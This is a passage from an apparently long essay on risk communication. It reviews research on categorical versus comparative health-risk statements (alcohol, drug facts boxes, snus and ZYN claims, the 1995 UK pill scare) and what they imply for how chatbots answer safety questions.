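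The groups are useful to people who know what they mean. Cancer Care Ontario uses them to decide which carcinogens to look for in the province, according to its *The International Agency for Research on Cancer’s carcinogen classifications support cancer prevention* (2020). An agency like that then measures exposure and estimates the risk. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an American legal advocacy group, complains that courts and regulators often skip these steps and treat the classification as proof of real-world danger. A chatbot also skips them when it answers "Is bacon safe?" with "It's a Group 1 carcinogen, like tobacco."

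### "No safe level" of alcohol

WHO's European office announced in January 2023 that no level of alcohol consumption is safe for health. It argued that alcohol causes cancer and that researchers have not found an amount below which the effect disappears. Newer research still finds harm at low levels. For example, *One Drink of Alcohol a Day Raises Your Risk of 10 Cancers* (Nield, 2026) reports on a study of people who have one drink a day.

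The best-known figures on the overall risk come from the Global Burden of Disease study, which *The Lancet* published in 2018. It estimated how many people in 100,000 would develop one of 23 alcohol-related health problems in a year:

| Drinks per day | Cases per 100,000 people a year | Extra cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 914 | – |
| 1 | 918 | 4 |
| 2 | 977 | 63 |
| 5 | 1,252 | 338 |

The study concluded that the safest amount was none. The statistician David Spiegelhalter replied that there is no safe level of driving either, yet governments don't advise people to avoid driving. By these figures, having one drink a day for a year is worthwhile for anyone who would accept a 1 in 25,000 chance of such an illness to do so. At five drinks a day the chance is about 1 in 300. "No safe level" applies to both amounts, so a heavy drinker can't learn from it how much cutting down to one a day would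 lower the risk.

The disagreement is partly about what "safe" means. In "no safe level", it means no added risk. Most drugs that the FDA calls safe would not meet that definition.

The evidence on light drinking is also less settled than the slogan. It comes mostly from observing people who chose how much to drink, and some of the non-drinkers had quit because they were already ill. In 2022, the Global Burden of Disease researchers divided their data by age and region and found that small amounts might benefit some people over 40, but not younger adults. *A clearer picture of drinking and disease* (Laine Perfas, 2026) reports that scientists are still trying to reconcile findings of benefit and harm.

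The best defence of the slogan "no safe level" is that many people don't know about alcohol's harms. Global Issues' *Health workers tackle taboos over drinking with new AI tool* (2026) quotes WHO Europe's alcohol adviser, Carina Ferreira-Borges, on women who develop breast cancer when no one had told them alcohol was a risk. For someone who believes a daily glass of wine is good for them, the slogan corrects the more important mistake.

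The US government, by contrast, has replaced a categorical limit with comparative advice. Until January 2026, its dietary guidelines set a limit of two drinks a day for men and one for women. The new edition drops the limits and simply advises people to drink less, as DiNapoli and Rumney reported for Reuters. The comparison is with whatever the reader drinks now, so someone who goes from ten drinks a day to nine has followed the advice. The Consumer Federation of America calls the advice "incontrovertibly accurate" but regrets the loss of the limits.

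The AASLD, an association of liver specialists, also objected to the loss of clear limits. AARP's *What the New Dietary Guidelines Say About Alcohol* quotes a Johns Hopkins researcher who called the old limits "imperfect but useful as a risk-communication tool". KFF's *New Federal Guidelines for Alcohol Use* (2026) suggests the change could lead to more deaths. That may be right, but alcohol-induced deaths rose by about 50% in the decade to 2024, while the limits were in force, so the limits can't have had much effect.

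According to AJMC (2026), the new guidelines still give a flat "no" to drinking for people who are pregnant, in recovery from alcohol use disorder, or unable to control how much they drink. In pregnancy, the harm falls on the child, who gets no benefit from the drink. For someone who can't stop at one drink, the risk of one drink is the wrong figure to use.

### The case for categories

However carefully a risk is described, the listener still has to decide whether to take the tablet. *Rational decision making in medicine* makes this point in relation to thresholds, noting that evidence lies on a continuum but a decision to act is either yes or no.

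Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, gives a reason to think that a verdict serves people better than figures do. According to the theory, people store both the exact details of information, such as "2 in 1,000", and its gist, such as "unlikely but serious". They forget the details sooner, and adults mostly base their decisions on the gist even when they remember the numbers. Suppose one user of the painkiller remembers the risk of a bleed as 1 in 100 and another remembers it as zero. The second user's figure is closer to 2 in 1,000, but only the first user will take black stools seriously as a possible sign of bleeding.

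On this view, an answer should be judged by the gist people take from it, and they may take none from figures without an interpretation. The gist can be a comparison as well as a verdict. The theory holds that people start with the simplest distinction, between some risk and no risk, and move on to "more" and "less" when that doesn't separate the options. If two painkillers can both cause bleeding, for example, "safer for your stomach" is a more useful gist than "safe" or "not safe".

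Some evidence favours all-or-nothing thinking about risk. Mills, Reyna and Estrada (2008) found that teenagers who endorsed the principle that no risk is better than some risk were less likely to be sexually active than those who endorsed only the principle that less risk is better than more. This was a correlation, and cautious teenagers may prefer cautious principles. Still, people who think in degrees of risk may talk themselves into taking risks.

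Categories also help people who struggle with numbers. Many adults can't reliably turn 1 in 1,000 into a percentage, and replacing the numbers with careful prose doesn't necessarily help. Pink Sheet (2018) describes research, considered by FDA's advisers that year, in which pregnant women believed a drug was harmful even though its label described it as safe in scientific terms. People in another study rated antidepressants as slightly riskier in pregnancy than thalidomide, which is notorious for causing birth defects. A plain "yes, you can take this" might have prevented both mistakes.

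In an emergency, delay is harmful. If someone has passed out after mixing opioids and ketamine, their friend needs to be told to call an ambulance. A comparison with other drug combinations would waste time, and no plausible figure would change what the friend should do.

A firm "no" is also the right answer for firm contraindications, because the risk is above any sensible threshold. Parents of a two-month-old don't need a figure for the danger of giving water, since there is almost no benefit to weigh against it. A firm "no" is easy to build into a system that checks prescriptions. Computer support designed to reduce the use of contraindicated drugs in pregnant patients made prescribing safer in *Randomized trial to improve prescribing safety during pregnancy* (Raebel, Carroll and Kelleher, 2007). This supports having a clear list of drugs to stop, although the trial didn't test how to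 word the warning.

### People who will do it anyway

A flat "no" helps only if the asker might follow it, and harm reduction starts from the fact that some people won't. Someone who has decided to take two party drugs tonight could use advice about taking less, leaving time between doses or having a sober friend present. Refusing to give it may send them to a worse source.

The usual reply is that any other answer may sound like permission. Someone hoping for a yes can hear "safer if you take less" as "safe if you take less." Similarly, a limit of two drinks a day can sound like a recommendation to have two.

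Both effects could be real, so the better answer depends on which is larger. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 100 people ask about a drug combination. After a flat "no", 60 of them take it anyway and 10% of those, or 6 people, come to serious harm. After a "no" followed by advice on reducing the danger, 75 take it. If the advice lowers their risk to 6%, between 4 and 5 people come to serious harm, so the longer answer is better even though more people take the combination. If it lowers the risk only to 9%, nearly 7 do, and the flat "no" is better. At 8%, both answers lead to the same number of people harmed.

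The best evidence on whether people take help with safety as permission comes from needle exchanges, which give clean needles to people who inject drugs. Reviews have generally found that people share fewer needles and that drug use does not rise, contrary to what opponents feared. This is weaker evidence about chatbots, because people who go to a needle exchange already inject, while those who ask a chatbot about a drug may be regular users, worried parents or teenagers who haven't decided whether to take it. The chatbot often can't tell which.

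## Does comparing risks help people judge them?

A figure such as "2 in 1,000" is precise, but someone who has never compared the risks of drugs may not know whether it is large or small. Psychologists call this a problem of evaluability, meaning how easily a person can tell whether a value is good or bad without a comparison. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) argued that when people can't evaluate a value, they largely ignore it and rely on whatever else they know about the option. They give the same value more weight when they see two options together.

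### Numbers that are hard to judge alone

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment in which 202 students said how much they would pay for CD changers. One changer held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. All the students knew that less distortion meant better sound, but few could have said whether 0.01% was good or bad. Some students priced both changers and others saw only one. Half of the groups also learned that ratings on the market ran from 0.002% (best) to 0.012% (worst).

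| What students saw | Price for 5 discs, 0.003% | Price for 20 discs, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Both machines | $228 | $204 |
| One machine | $212 | $256 |
| Both machines, plus the market range | $222 | $186 |
| One machine, plus the market range | $222 | $177 |

Students who saw only one machine, and weren't told the range of distortion on the market, paid more for the one that held 20 discs, because they could judge its capacity but not its sound. Students who saw both preferred the one with less distortion. Students who saw only the 20-disc machine also valued it less if they were told the range, because they then knew that its 0.01% distortion was near the worst on the market.

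In another experiment, Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a university applicant from her score on an exam they had never heard of. Each student saw one of four scores and gave a rating from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good):

| What students knew about the exam | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average score is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
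| Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students who knew only the average sorted the scores into good and bad, and hardly distinguished 1,300 from 1,400. Those who knew the range gave four clearly different ratings. A claim like "safer than the other tablet" is more like the average than the range, because it places the drug on one side of a single reference point. People may therefore decide that the drug is "the good one" with little sense of how safe it is.

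Neither experiment was about health. The first also shows that comparison can lead people to use a number without helping them judge how much it should matter. Distortion of 0.01% is too faint for most people to hear, so the students who saw both machines paid extra for a difference they probably couldn't have heard.

### Drug facts boxes

The best-known test of side-by-side figures in medicine is the drug facts box, a one-page summary built around a table of what happened to people who took a drug and people who didn't. For the painkiller, with invented figures for pain as well as for bleeding, the core of the box might look like this:

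| Over one year | Without the painkiller | With the painkiller |
|---|---|---|
| Knee pain much better | 300 in 1,000 | 500 in 1,000 |
| Serious stomach bleed | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 |

Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch, professors at Dartmouth Medical School, published two randomised trials of the drug facts box in 2009. They showed people advertisements for two invented brands, according to The Dartmouth's *Profs say fact boxes needed for drug ads* (2009). One group's advertisements came with a facts box, and the other group's came with the "brief summary", the small print that normally accompanies drug advertisements in American magazines. The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, reported that participants were aged 35 to 70 and answered questions by post. For the trial of heart drugs, the researchers found participants by dialling random telephone numbers, according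 to the registration entry reproduced in MedPath's *The Drug Facts Box*.

The first trial, with 231 people, compared two kinds of heartburn drug, an H2 blocker and a proton-pump inhibitor. The proton-pump inhibitor worked much better, and the side effects were similar. When people were asked which drug they would take if they had bad heartburn and both were free, 68% of those with the box chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those with the brief summary. The box also helped people compare the harms, as 80% of those with it recognised that the side effects were similar, compared with 38% of those without it.

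The second trial, with 219 people, used a statin and the blood thinner Plavix, both for preventing heart disease. According to Dartmouth Medicine, 72% of people with the box correctly identified how much the statin reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of those without it. Of those without the box, 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more.

These differences are large, but the trials can't show how much of the improvement came from comparison. The brief summary listed side effects but gave no data on how well the drug worked, so people who read it had to guess. The trials therefore tested having figures against not having them. A fairer test of comparison would give everyone the same figures and set them side by side for only half the participants.

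The box also differs from "safer than" because it shows how large both risks are as well as which is higher. Evidence that the box works therefore supports putting absolute risks next to each other. It offers much less support for having a chatbot rank two drugs without giving figures.

### What the systematic reviews found

Making Numbers Meaningful, a project led by the health informatics researcher Jessica Ancker with Brian Zikmund-Fisher and others, has reviewed the experiments on how to present health numbers to the public. The researchers found 316 articles on probabilities, published up to 2020, and graded the evidence on each question. Evidence counted as strong only if it included at least two credible findings that agreed.

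The best-supported conclusion about comparisons is that relative figures influence people more than absolute ones. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, found strong evidence that a treatment seems more effective when people read that it halves a risk than when they read that it cuts the risk from 30% to 15%. People are also more willing to take the treatment when they read the relative figure. Of 17 findings on willingness to act, 14 showed this effect and three showed no clear difference.

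That is evidence of persuasion, but not necessarily of better judgement, since "half the risk" can describe a large benefit or a tiny one. Benda and colleagues decline to call any format better overall, and advise communicators to consider these effects when choosing one.

People can react differently to two comparisons that give the same absolute figures. They worry less about a drug's side effect when they read that 10 in 100 people would have it anyway and the drug adds 3 more than when they read "13 in 100" with the drug beside "10 in 100" without it. The evidence for this is moderate. Perhaps the first version draws attention to the 3 cases the drug adds, while the second makes people think about all 13, most of which the drug didn't cause. If so, the lower worry is more reasonable, but the experiments didn't test that.

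There is much less evidence on whether comparisons help people understand risks. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, found only 35 studies of how well people could find, rank or calculate differences in risk. People seem to be better at picking the most effective of several treatments when they see relative reductions, and better at working out the size of a benefit when they see a pair of absolute risks, though the evidence for both findings is weak. If so, a relative figure would suit someone who only has to choose between two tablets, but someone deciding whether to take any tablet would need both absolute risks.

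One study in that review comes close to testing the words "safer than". Participants saw a table much like a drug facts box, with or without labels stating which drug had the higher rate of each outcome. The labels made no difference to how well they answered questions about the figures, so the ranking seems to have been obvious already to those who read the numbers. A single study is weak evidence, though, and the words might still help people who skip tables.

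*How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reports moderate evidence that mentioning the chance of some other event, such as a car accident, doesn't change how large a health risk seems. Telling people the population average alongside their own risk had inconsistent effects, with about half of 15 findings showing some influence.

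This may not contradict the work on evaluability, although that work predicts that a reference point should help. In the exam experiment, knowing the range of scores made low scores look worse and high scores look better. These changes cancelled out, so the average of the four ratings was 5.5 among students who knew the range and 5.4 among those who knew nothing about the exam. An experiment can miss this effect if it presents one risk, with and without a comparison, and measures only how large the risk seems. To detect it, researchers have to vary the risk and check whether people with a comparison respond more to the change. The reviews' term for this outcome is "discrimination", and very few studies measured it.

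Newer trials have mostly tested formats for numbers, not comparative claims, but two of them are relevant here. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* is a 2025 trial in which 329 medical and psychology students had to work out how likely someone with a positive test was to have a disease. They were right 36.2% of the time when given counts of people and 21.6% of the time when given likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is itself a comparison, because it measures how many times more likely a positive result is in someone with the disease than in someone without it. The advantage of counts wasn't statistically clear among the psychology students.

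The other trial, *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* (2024), used a hypothetical decision about treatment after breast cancer. Women who saw no probabilities rated the risk of hormone treatment at 7.3 on average, compared with 6.4 for women who saw them as a picture. So people don't necessarily assume a risk is small when they aren't given figures. The format had no significant effect on which treatment the women said they would choose.

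### "Less harmful than smoking"

Tobacco researchers have tested comparative safety claims more directly than drug researchers have. Cigarettes are an unusually good comparison because nearly everyone knows smoking is very dangerous, and many people wrongly believe the alternatives are just as bad. In one survey, about three-quarters of American smokers thought snus, a moist Swedish tobacco held under the lip, was at least as harmful as cigarettes.

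A 2019 online experiment tested messages that compared e-cigarettes with cigarettes. The participants were 1,400 American adults who smoked or had recently quit. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see one of three plain comparisons, one of three comparisons with stronger anti-smoking elements in the design, or a control message. Both kinds of comparison made people more likely to see e-cigarettes as less harmful than cigarettes, increased their intention to switch completely to e-cigarettes, and reduced their intention to smoke.

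Critics of such messages fear that smokers will add e-cigarettes to their cigarettes instead of replacing them. In the experiment, neither kind of message increased people's intentions to use both products relative to their intentions to switch completely or quit. People who saw the anti-smoking elements also felt more confident that they could quit than people who saw the plain comparisons.

The plain comparisons also lowered the perceived absolute risk of e-cigarettes. That can be a sensible inference, even though "less harmful than cigarettes" gives no absolute risk. Someone who is sure that cigarettes are very dangerous, and who thought e-cigarettes were equally dangerous, has to lower their estimate for e-cigarettes if they believe the message. But a reader who already thought e-cigarettes were far less harmful has no reason to lower theirs. The same message can therefore correct one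 reader and falsely reassure another, and a group average doesn't separate the two effects.

An experiment from Norway, published in 2020, set a categorical warning against two comparative ones. It showed 254 adults a picture of a snus box with one of four texts. Participants rated the harm of daily snus use and of daily smoking from 1 ("not health damaging at all") to 10 ("extremely health damaging"), first without the box and then while looking at it. The gap in this table is the rating for smoking minus the rating for snus:

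| Text on the box | Harm of snus, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| "Snus" only | 6.33 → 3.65 | 3.17 → 4.79 |
| Snus is damaging to your health | 5.64 → 5.33 | 3.62 → 3.55 |
| Snus is less damaging than smoking | 6.25 → 5.32 | 3.13 → 3.97 |
| Snus is 90% less damaging than smoking | 5.92 → 3.86 | 3.32 → 5.52 |

The categorical warning left people's views almost unchanged. Compared with that warning, the general claim slightly widened the gap between the perceived harms of snus and smoking, but its effect on the perceived harm of snus was too small to distinguish from chance. The 90% claim had a much larger effect. For the change in the gap, partial eta squared (roughly the share of otherwise unexplained variation that the choice of label accounts for) was 0.05 for the general claim and 0.26 for the 90% claim, each compared with the warning.

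"Less damaging" could mean slightly less or far less damaging, and readers seem to have assumed the difference was small. An AI system that knows one option is far less risky should therefore say how much less risky it is, using a figure it can defend. The 90% came from the judgements of an expert panel, as did the better-known estimate that e-cigarettes are 95% less harmful than cigarettes.

The box with no warning reduced the perceived harm of snus more than either comparison did, even though it gave no information. A fall in perceived harm therefore doesn't prove that people have learned something. Part of the fall may be due to a change in the question, because participants first rated the harm according to their current knowledge, then gave their thoughts on seeing the box. The gap between the ratings for snus and smoking is better evidence of learning. The averages imply that ratings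 for smoking also fell by about a point among people who saw the box without a warning, but barely moved among those who saw the 90% claim. The 90% claim seems to have changed how people ranked the two products, while the missing warning made tobacco in general seem less harmful.

The participants came from university Facebook groups and a website for people who want to quit tobacco, so they were probably better educated and more interested in the subject than most Norwegians. Their ratings also can't be checked for accuracy, because nobody knows which number from 1 to 10 is correct for snus.

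### Modified-risk claims

In the United States, a company can't advertise a tobacco product as less harmful than another without the FDA's permission. Congress introduced this rule in 2009, after smokers had believed for decades that "light" cigarettes were safer. To claim lower risk, the company must show that the product, as people actually use it, significantly reduces harm to individual tobacco users and benefits the population as a whole, including people who don't use tobacco. When long-term evidence about disease isn't yet available, the FDA can issue a separate kind of order that allows the company to claim reduced exposure to harmful substances. For either claim, the company must show that the public can understand it.

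The population test matters because a comparison that is right for a smoker also reaches people who don't smoke. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a product does a tenth of the harm of cigarettes. Each smoker who switches completely avoids nine-tenths of the harm of smoking, and each non-user who takes up the product adds one-tenth. The claim does more good than harm as long as it attracts fewer than nine non-users for every smoker who switches. If one in ten of those new users goes on to smoke, the limit falls to between four and five. Regulators can estimate these numbers only roughly, and the claim does less good if some of the smokers who switch would otherwise have quit altogether.

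The FDA first permitted a modified-risk claim in 2019, for General Snus. In mid-2026, it allowed the same kind of claim for 20 ZYN nicotine pouches (Weaver, *FDA authorizes 20 ZYN nicotine pouches to be marketed with modified risk*, 2026). The pouches are small sachets that people place under the lip, and they contain nicotine but no tobacco leaf. They had been on authorised sale since January 2025 (The News International, *US Food and Drug Administration approves ZYN nicotine pouch risk modification claim*, 2026). The approved wording begins "Using ZYN instead of cigarettes puts you at a lower risk of" and then lists diseases including mouth cancer, lung cancer, heart disease and stroke.

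This is a more careful claim than "ZYN is safer". It specifies the harms and what ZYN is being compared with, and "instead of" limits it to people who replace their cigarettes. It doesn't apply to someone who smokes as much as before and uses pouches at work. But the claim doesn't include the size of the reduction, which made the most difference in the Norwegian experiment, or address whether a person who doesn't smoke should start using pouches. According to NewsRadio WFLA's *FDA Allows Modified Risk Claim For Zyn Pouches* (2026), some experts feared that people would misinterpret the claim, while others argued that it would encourage smokers to switch to something less harmful.

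Earlier research gives some support to both sides. In a study sponsored by the manufacturer of General Snus, smokers who read that snus presented lower risks than cigarettes said they were more likely to buy it. When the wording was "substantially lower", so did people who had never used snus or had only tried it. The stronger wording may therefore both inform smokers better and attract more people who have nothing to gain from the product.

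### From understanding to behaviour

The drug facts box trials tested understanding, using questions that had right answers, while the Norwegian and e-cigarette experiments measured perception and intention. Success on one of these measures doesn't guarantee success on another. In Norway, the labels changed how harmful snus seemed but had no detectable effect on whether people intended to use it. Current users rated their likelihood of using it at about 8.5 out of 10 and non-users rated theirs at about 1.5, so most people had evidently decided before they saw the labels.

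Few studies follow people for long enough to see what they do. Those that did in the review by Benda and colleagues found that presentation had little effect. In one, people were equally likely to have bowel cancer screening within six months whether they received the risks and benefits as numbers or in words. In another, the kind of chart patients saw made no difference to whether they were keeping to their medication or lifestyle changes three months later. Neither study tested a claim like "safer than", but both suggest that presentation has less influence on behaviour than on answers to a questionnaire.

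One trial tested whether comparative information changes what smokers do. Smokers who were trying to quit received nicotine lozenges, snus, or snus with an explanation of how its risks compare with those of smoking. The explanation didn't change how much snus people used, and quit rates were similar in all three groups. Fewer than 1.5% of participants stayed off cigarettes for the whole year, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

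## When does a comparison mislead?

A true comparison can leave people with a false belief, often because it omits the baseline risk. Adding the baseline corrects much of the mistake. In other cases, people have all the figures they need and the comparison still leads them to a worse judgement.

### Twice a small risk

On 19 October 1995, the Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised the British government, warned that "third-generation" contraceptive pills carried twice the risk of a blood clot in the veins as older pills. About 1.5 million British women, half of all pill users, were taking the affected brands, according to The Pharma Letter's *Panic follows UK's oral contraceptive warning*. The committee advised them to keep taking their pills and see a doctor about changing, but thousands stopped taking them.

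Gigerenzer (2009) reports in *Making sense of health statistics* that one in every 7,000 women on the older contraceptive pills had a clot, compared with two in every 7,000 on the newer ones. The risk was twice as high on the newer pills, but the difference was only 1 in 7,000. He cites an estimate that the scare led to 13,000 extra abortions in England and Wales the following year. Gigerenzer and four colleagues add in *Scientific American Mind* (2009) that there was one extra birth for each extra abortion. *The Independent* reported an estimate of 10,000 extra abortions among 30,000 extra conceptions.

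The warning probably caused most of this. Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health Information and Health Outcomes*, compared the months before and after the announcement with the same months of the previous year. They attributed a 7% rise in conceptions and a 9% rise in abortions to the warning, with most of the effect among women under 25.

The main change after the October 1995 warning was a switch from third-generation pills to older ones, so the popular story that women gave up the pill in a panic is only partly right. Martin, Hilton and Kerry (1997), in *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use*, checked the records of 100 general practices and found that the share of women with a prescription for any pill had fallen by only 3.5% after six months. Women who were on the pill when the warning came out were no more likely to have stopped by then than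 in the previous year. The extra pregnancies are therefore more likely to have come from short gaps in use, mistakes in switching and women who never started. Martin and colleagues recommend that any future warning explain how to switch, which stating a baseline risk would not have done.

Later evidence largely supports the comparison itself. A later analysis of nearly 400,000 woman-years of pill use, summarised by the Guttmacher Institute, found 37 to 41 clots per 100,000 women a year on third-generation pills and 20 to 23 on the older type. An earlier analysis of the same database had found no difference, but it controlled less well for other causes of clots. After the mass switch, 35 pill users in the data had clots, while the researchers would have expected 44 without the switch.

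The warning did harm by leading to unwanted pregnancies, not by increasing the number of clots. Critics often point out that pregnancy is more likely to cause a clot than the pill is, which is true for an individual woman but doesn't show that the warning raised the total. The share of pill users on third-generation brands fell from 53% to 18%, which is roughly a million women. At one clot prevented per 7,000 women a year, the switch would have prevented about 150 clots annually. The Independent's *A bitter pill to swallow* puts the risk in pregnancy at twice that of a third-generation pill, so 26,000 extra pregnancies would have caused about 15 clots.

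Regulators reviewed the same comparison in 2013, and this time they gave the baseline. The figures come from the European Medicines Agency's *Combined hormonal contraceptives*:

| Women | Blood clots per 10,000 women a year |
|---|---|
| Not pregnant and not using a combined pill, patch or ring | About 2 |
| Using an older type (levonorgestrel, norethisterone or norgestimate) | 5–7 |
| Using a newer type (gestodene, desogestrel or drospirenone) | 9–12 |

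This table shows that the newer pills are riskier than the older ones, and that about 9,990 users in 10,000 have no clot in a year. The agency added that women taking these contraceptives without problems had no reason to stop.

These absolute risks are about four times as high as the ones behind the 1995 warning, but the ratio between the two types of pill has hardly changed. Someone who remembered "about double" from 1995 would be closer to current estimates than someone who remembered "one in 7,000". Answers should therefore give both the comparison and the absolute figures.

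### Testing the wording

In *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication*, Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills (2004) tested relative and absolute wording on 952 adults in Michigan. Interviewers asked them by telephone to imagine a friend who was very likely to get a crippling bone disease but could greatly reduce the chance by taking a daily drug. About two-thirds (66.8%) said they would recommend the drug. Some then heard that it would also "double her risk of breast cancer", and others that it would raise the risk "from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000". Recommendations fell by more than two-thirds among people who heard "double", and by less among those who heard the figures.

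Respondents also heard, before or after this, that the drug would cut the friend's risk of heart disease "by more than half" or "from 1 in 200 to 1 in 500". Per 10,000 women, that is 30 fewer cases of heart disease for one extra case of breast cancer. Giving both facts as absolute risks reduced the error but did not remove it. People who got them that way were twice as likely to recommend the drug as people who got both as relative risks, but they still recommended it only two-thirds as often as people had before hearing either fact, although the drug now looked better on balance.

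People who heard "double" may have reasoned sensibly from the wrong baseline. About one American woman in eight gets breast cancer in her lifetime, and doubling a risk of that size would be a good reason to refuse a drug. The figure of 1 in 10,000 corrected that assumption. This would also explain why the wording of the heart benefit made no difference, since Hembroff and colleagues suggest that the stated risk of heart disease was close to what people already believed. If so, a bare relative risk does the most harm when people are most wrong about the baseline.

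Berry and colleagues tested in 2006 whether stating the baseline risk helps people judge an increase in risk. They told 268 women in Reading about a risk from the contraceptive pill, giving the increase as a relative risk, an absolute risk or a "number needed to harm" (how many people must take a drug for one more of them to be harmed). Half of the women also got the baseline risk. Those women estimated the risk more accurately, and the format no longer made a difference, but their estimates were still well above the true figure. Smith, Webster and Rubin (2020) rated the study's quality as moderate (12 out of 19) in *A systematic review of factors associated with side-effect expectations from medical interventions*.

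A writer can also mislead by putting benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute ones. Gigerenzer and his co-authors describe a leaflet on hormone replacement therapy. According to the leaflet, the treatment protected women against bowel cancer "by up to more than 50 percent", while the risk of breast cancer might rise by "0.6 percent (six in 1,000)". The 50 percent reduction amounted to fewer than six cases in 1,000, so the treatment caused more cancers than it prevented. Of 80 women who read the leaflet, 60 concluded the opposite. The comparison would have been easy if both figures had been given per 1,000 women.

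Relative figures influence doctors too. The same article reports that 91% of Danish general practitioners would recommend a drug when they saw its benefit as a relative risk reduction, and 63% when they saw the absolute reduction.

The baseline also has to be easy to notice. Stone, Sieck and colleagues (2003), in *Foreground:background salience*, asked students how much they would pay for a toothpaste that cut the risk of serious gum disease from 30 in 5,000 to 15 in 5,000. Some students saw the 30 and the 15 as rows of asterisks, with the 5,000 only as a number. Others saw pie charts of everyone at risk. The asterisk group offered 61 cents more on average, though both groups had the same information. Stone and colleagues think the asterisks drew attention to the people harmed and away from the people at risk. (Slices of 0.6% and 0.3% are also very hard to tell apart on a pie chart, so the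 charts may have hidden a real difference.)

### A comparator for every purpose

The 1995 pill studies could have been reported as good news. Ann Furedi, who wrote a review of the scare, told The Independent that the government could have announced that the pill was safer than people had thought. That announcement would have used the same data, but compared the pill's risk with earlier beliefs about it instead of with the risk of the older brands.

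Comparing unrelated activities gives a writer even more choice. *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (Slovic, Kraus and Covello, 1990) includes a table of estimated deaths per million people. Smoking a pack a day for 20 years causes 88,000. Eating four tablespoons of peanut butter a day causes 11, because peanuts can contain aflatoxin, a natural poison. Spending three years in a school with a little asbestos in the air causes 0.23. By these figures, smoking is 8,000 times as deadly as the peanut butter, which is about 48 times as deadly as the asbestos. A peanut company could cite the first comparison and an asbestos company the second, but neither would help anyone decide whether to eat peanut butter.

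Slovic and colleagues used the table in a mock trial of a company that had supplied the asbestos. The jurors were 117 people who had answered a newspaper advertisement. All of them learned that the asbestos added 0.23 deaths per million students. They rated the risk from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high) and gave a verdict on whether the company had exposed the school to unreasonable risk:

| What jurors saw before answering | Average risk rating | "Guilty" verdicts |
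|---|---|---|
| The asbestos figure alone | 3.53 | 54% |
| The figure and the table of other risks | 2.48 | 30% |
| The figure, the table and an expert's criticism of the table | 3.53 | 52% |

The table probably gave jurors a more accurate view of the size of the risk, since 0.23 in a million is tiny and a rating near the middle of the scale is too high. The drop in guilty verdicts is harder to justify. The critical expert accepted that the risk might be very low, but her main objection was that people who accept one risk don't have to accept every smaller one, especially when the smaller one falls on children who have no choice and gain nothing from it. The National Research Council's *Improving Risk Communication* (1989) gives the same warning about comparisons in general. In the mock trial, the criticism eliminated the changes in both the risk ratings and the verdicts, so jurors seem to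 have rejected the useful part of the comparison along with the bad argument.

In 2009 David Nutt, a psychiatrist who chaired the British government's advisory council on drugs, published an article comparing ecstasy with horse riding, which he presented as an addiction called "equasy". He estimated that riding caused a serious injury or other acute harm about once in 350 outings, and that ecstasy did so about once in 10,000 uses. The home secretary, Jacqui Smith, objected that the comparison trivialised the dangers of drugs.

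Nutt compared ecstasy with horse riding to ask why society tolerates one risk and punishes the other, and the comparison is a fair way to ask that. It is much less useful to someone at a party deciding whether to take a tablet, because they aren't choosing between ecstasy and riding. Compared with dancing all night and drinking only water, taking the tablet looks like an unnecessary danger. The figures also depend on what counts as one exposure and which harms count as serious, and they leave out harm that builds up over years of use.

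Covello, Sandman and Slovic had tried to sort good comparators from bad ones in a 1988 manual for managers of chemical plants. Its chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* ranks comparisons by how acceptable they are likely to be to a plant's neighbours. The right-hand column of this table adapts the ranking to the painkiller, with invented statements:

| Rank | Type of comparison | Painkiller version |
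|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | The same risk at another time, against a standard or in another estimate | "Newer studies put the risk of a bleed lower than older studies did" |
| 2 | Doing something against not doing it, or against an alternative | "Two users in 1,000 have a bleed, compared with one non-user in 1,000" |
| 3 | An average against a peak, or one cause of a harm against all its causes | "This tablet causes a small share of all stomach bleeds" |
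| 4 | A risk against its benefits or costs, or against another specific cause of the same harm | "Heavy drinking causes more bleeds than this tablet" |
| 5 (worst) | Unrelated risks | "Driving to the pharmacy is more dangerous" |

The ranking is about trust between a company and people who never chose to live with its emissions. Someone deciding whether to take a tablet most needs the comparisons in rank 2, because those are the options they are choosing between. For that rank, the manual rightly advises against leaving out alternatives that are less risky than the one being recommended. A chatbot that compares a painkiller only with a more dangerous painkiller, and doesn't mention physiotherapy, breaks this rule.

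The ranking was based on experience, not experiments, and research since then has given it mixed support. In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990), Roth, Morgan and colleagues asked four groups of people to judge 14 example statements from the manual. People rated the comparison of unrelated risks fairly favourably, which surprised Slovic and colleagues. They suggest it did well because a disclaimer said it was only meant to give a sense of scale. In *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (2001), a note posted with the full manual, Sandman accepts that research hasn't supported all of the manual's conclusions, but he stands by its warnings about the worst comparisons, especially when people are already angry. All of this concerns which comparisons people find acceptable, and people can like a comparison that misinforms them.

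Stating the absolute risk shows how large it is, but "less than riding a horse" still suggests that the risk is acceptable. It would help to add a comparison with something less risky, or to say that the comparison is only about size.

### "Safer" read as "safe"

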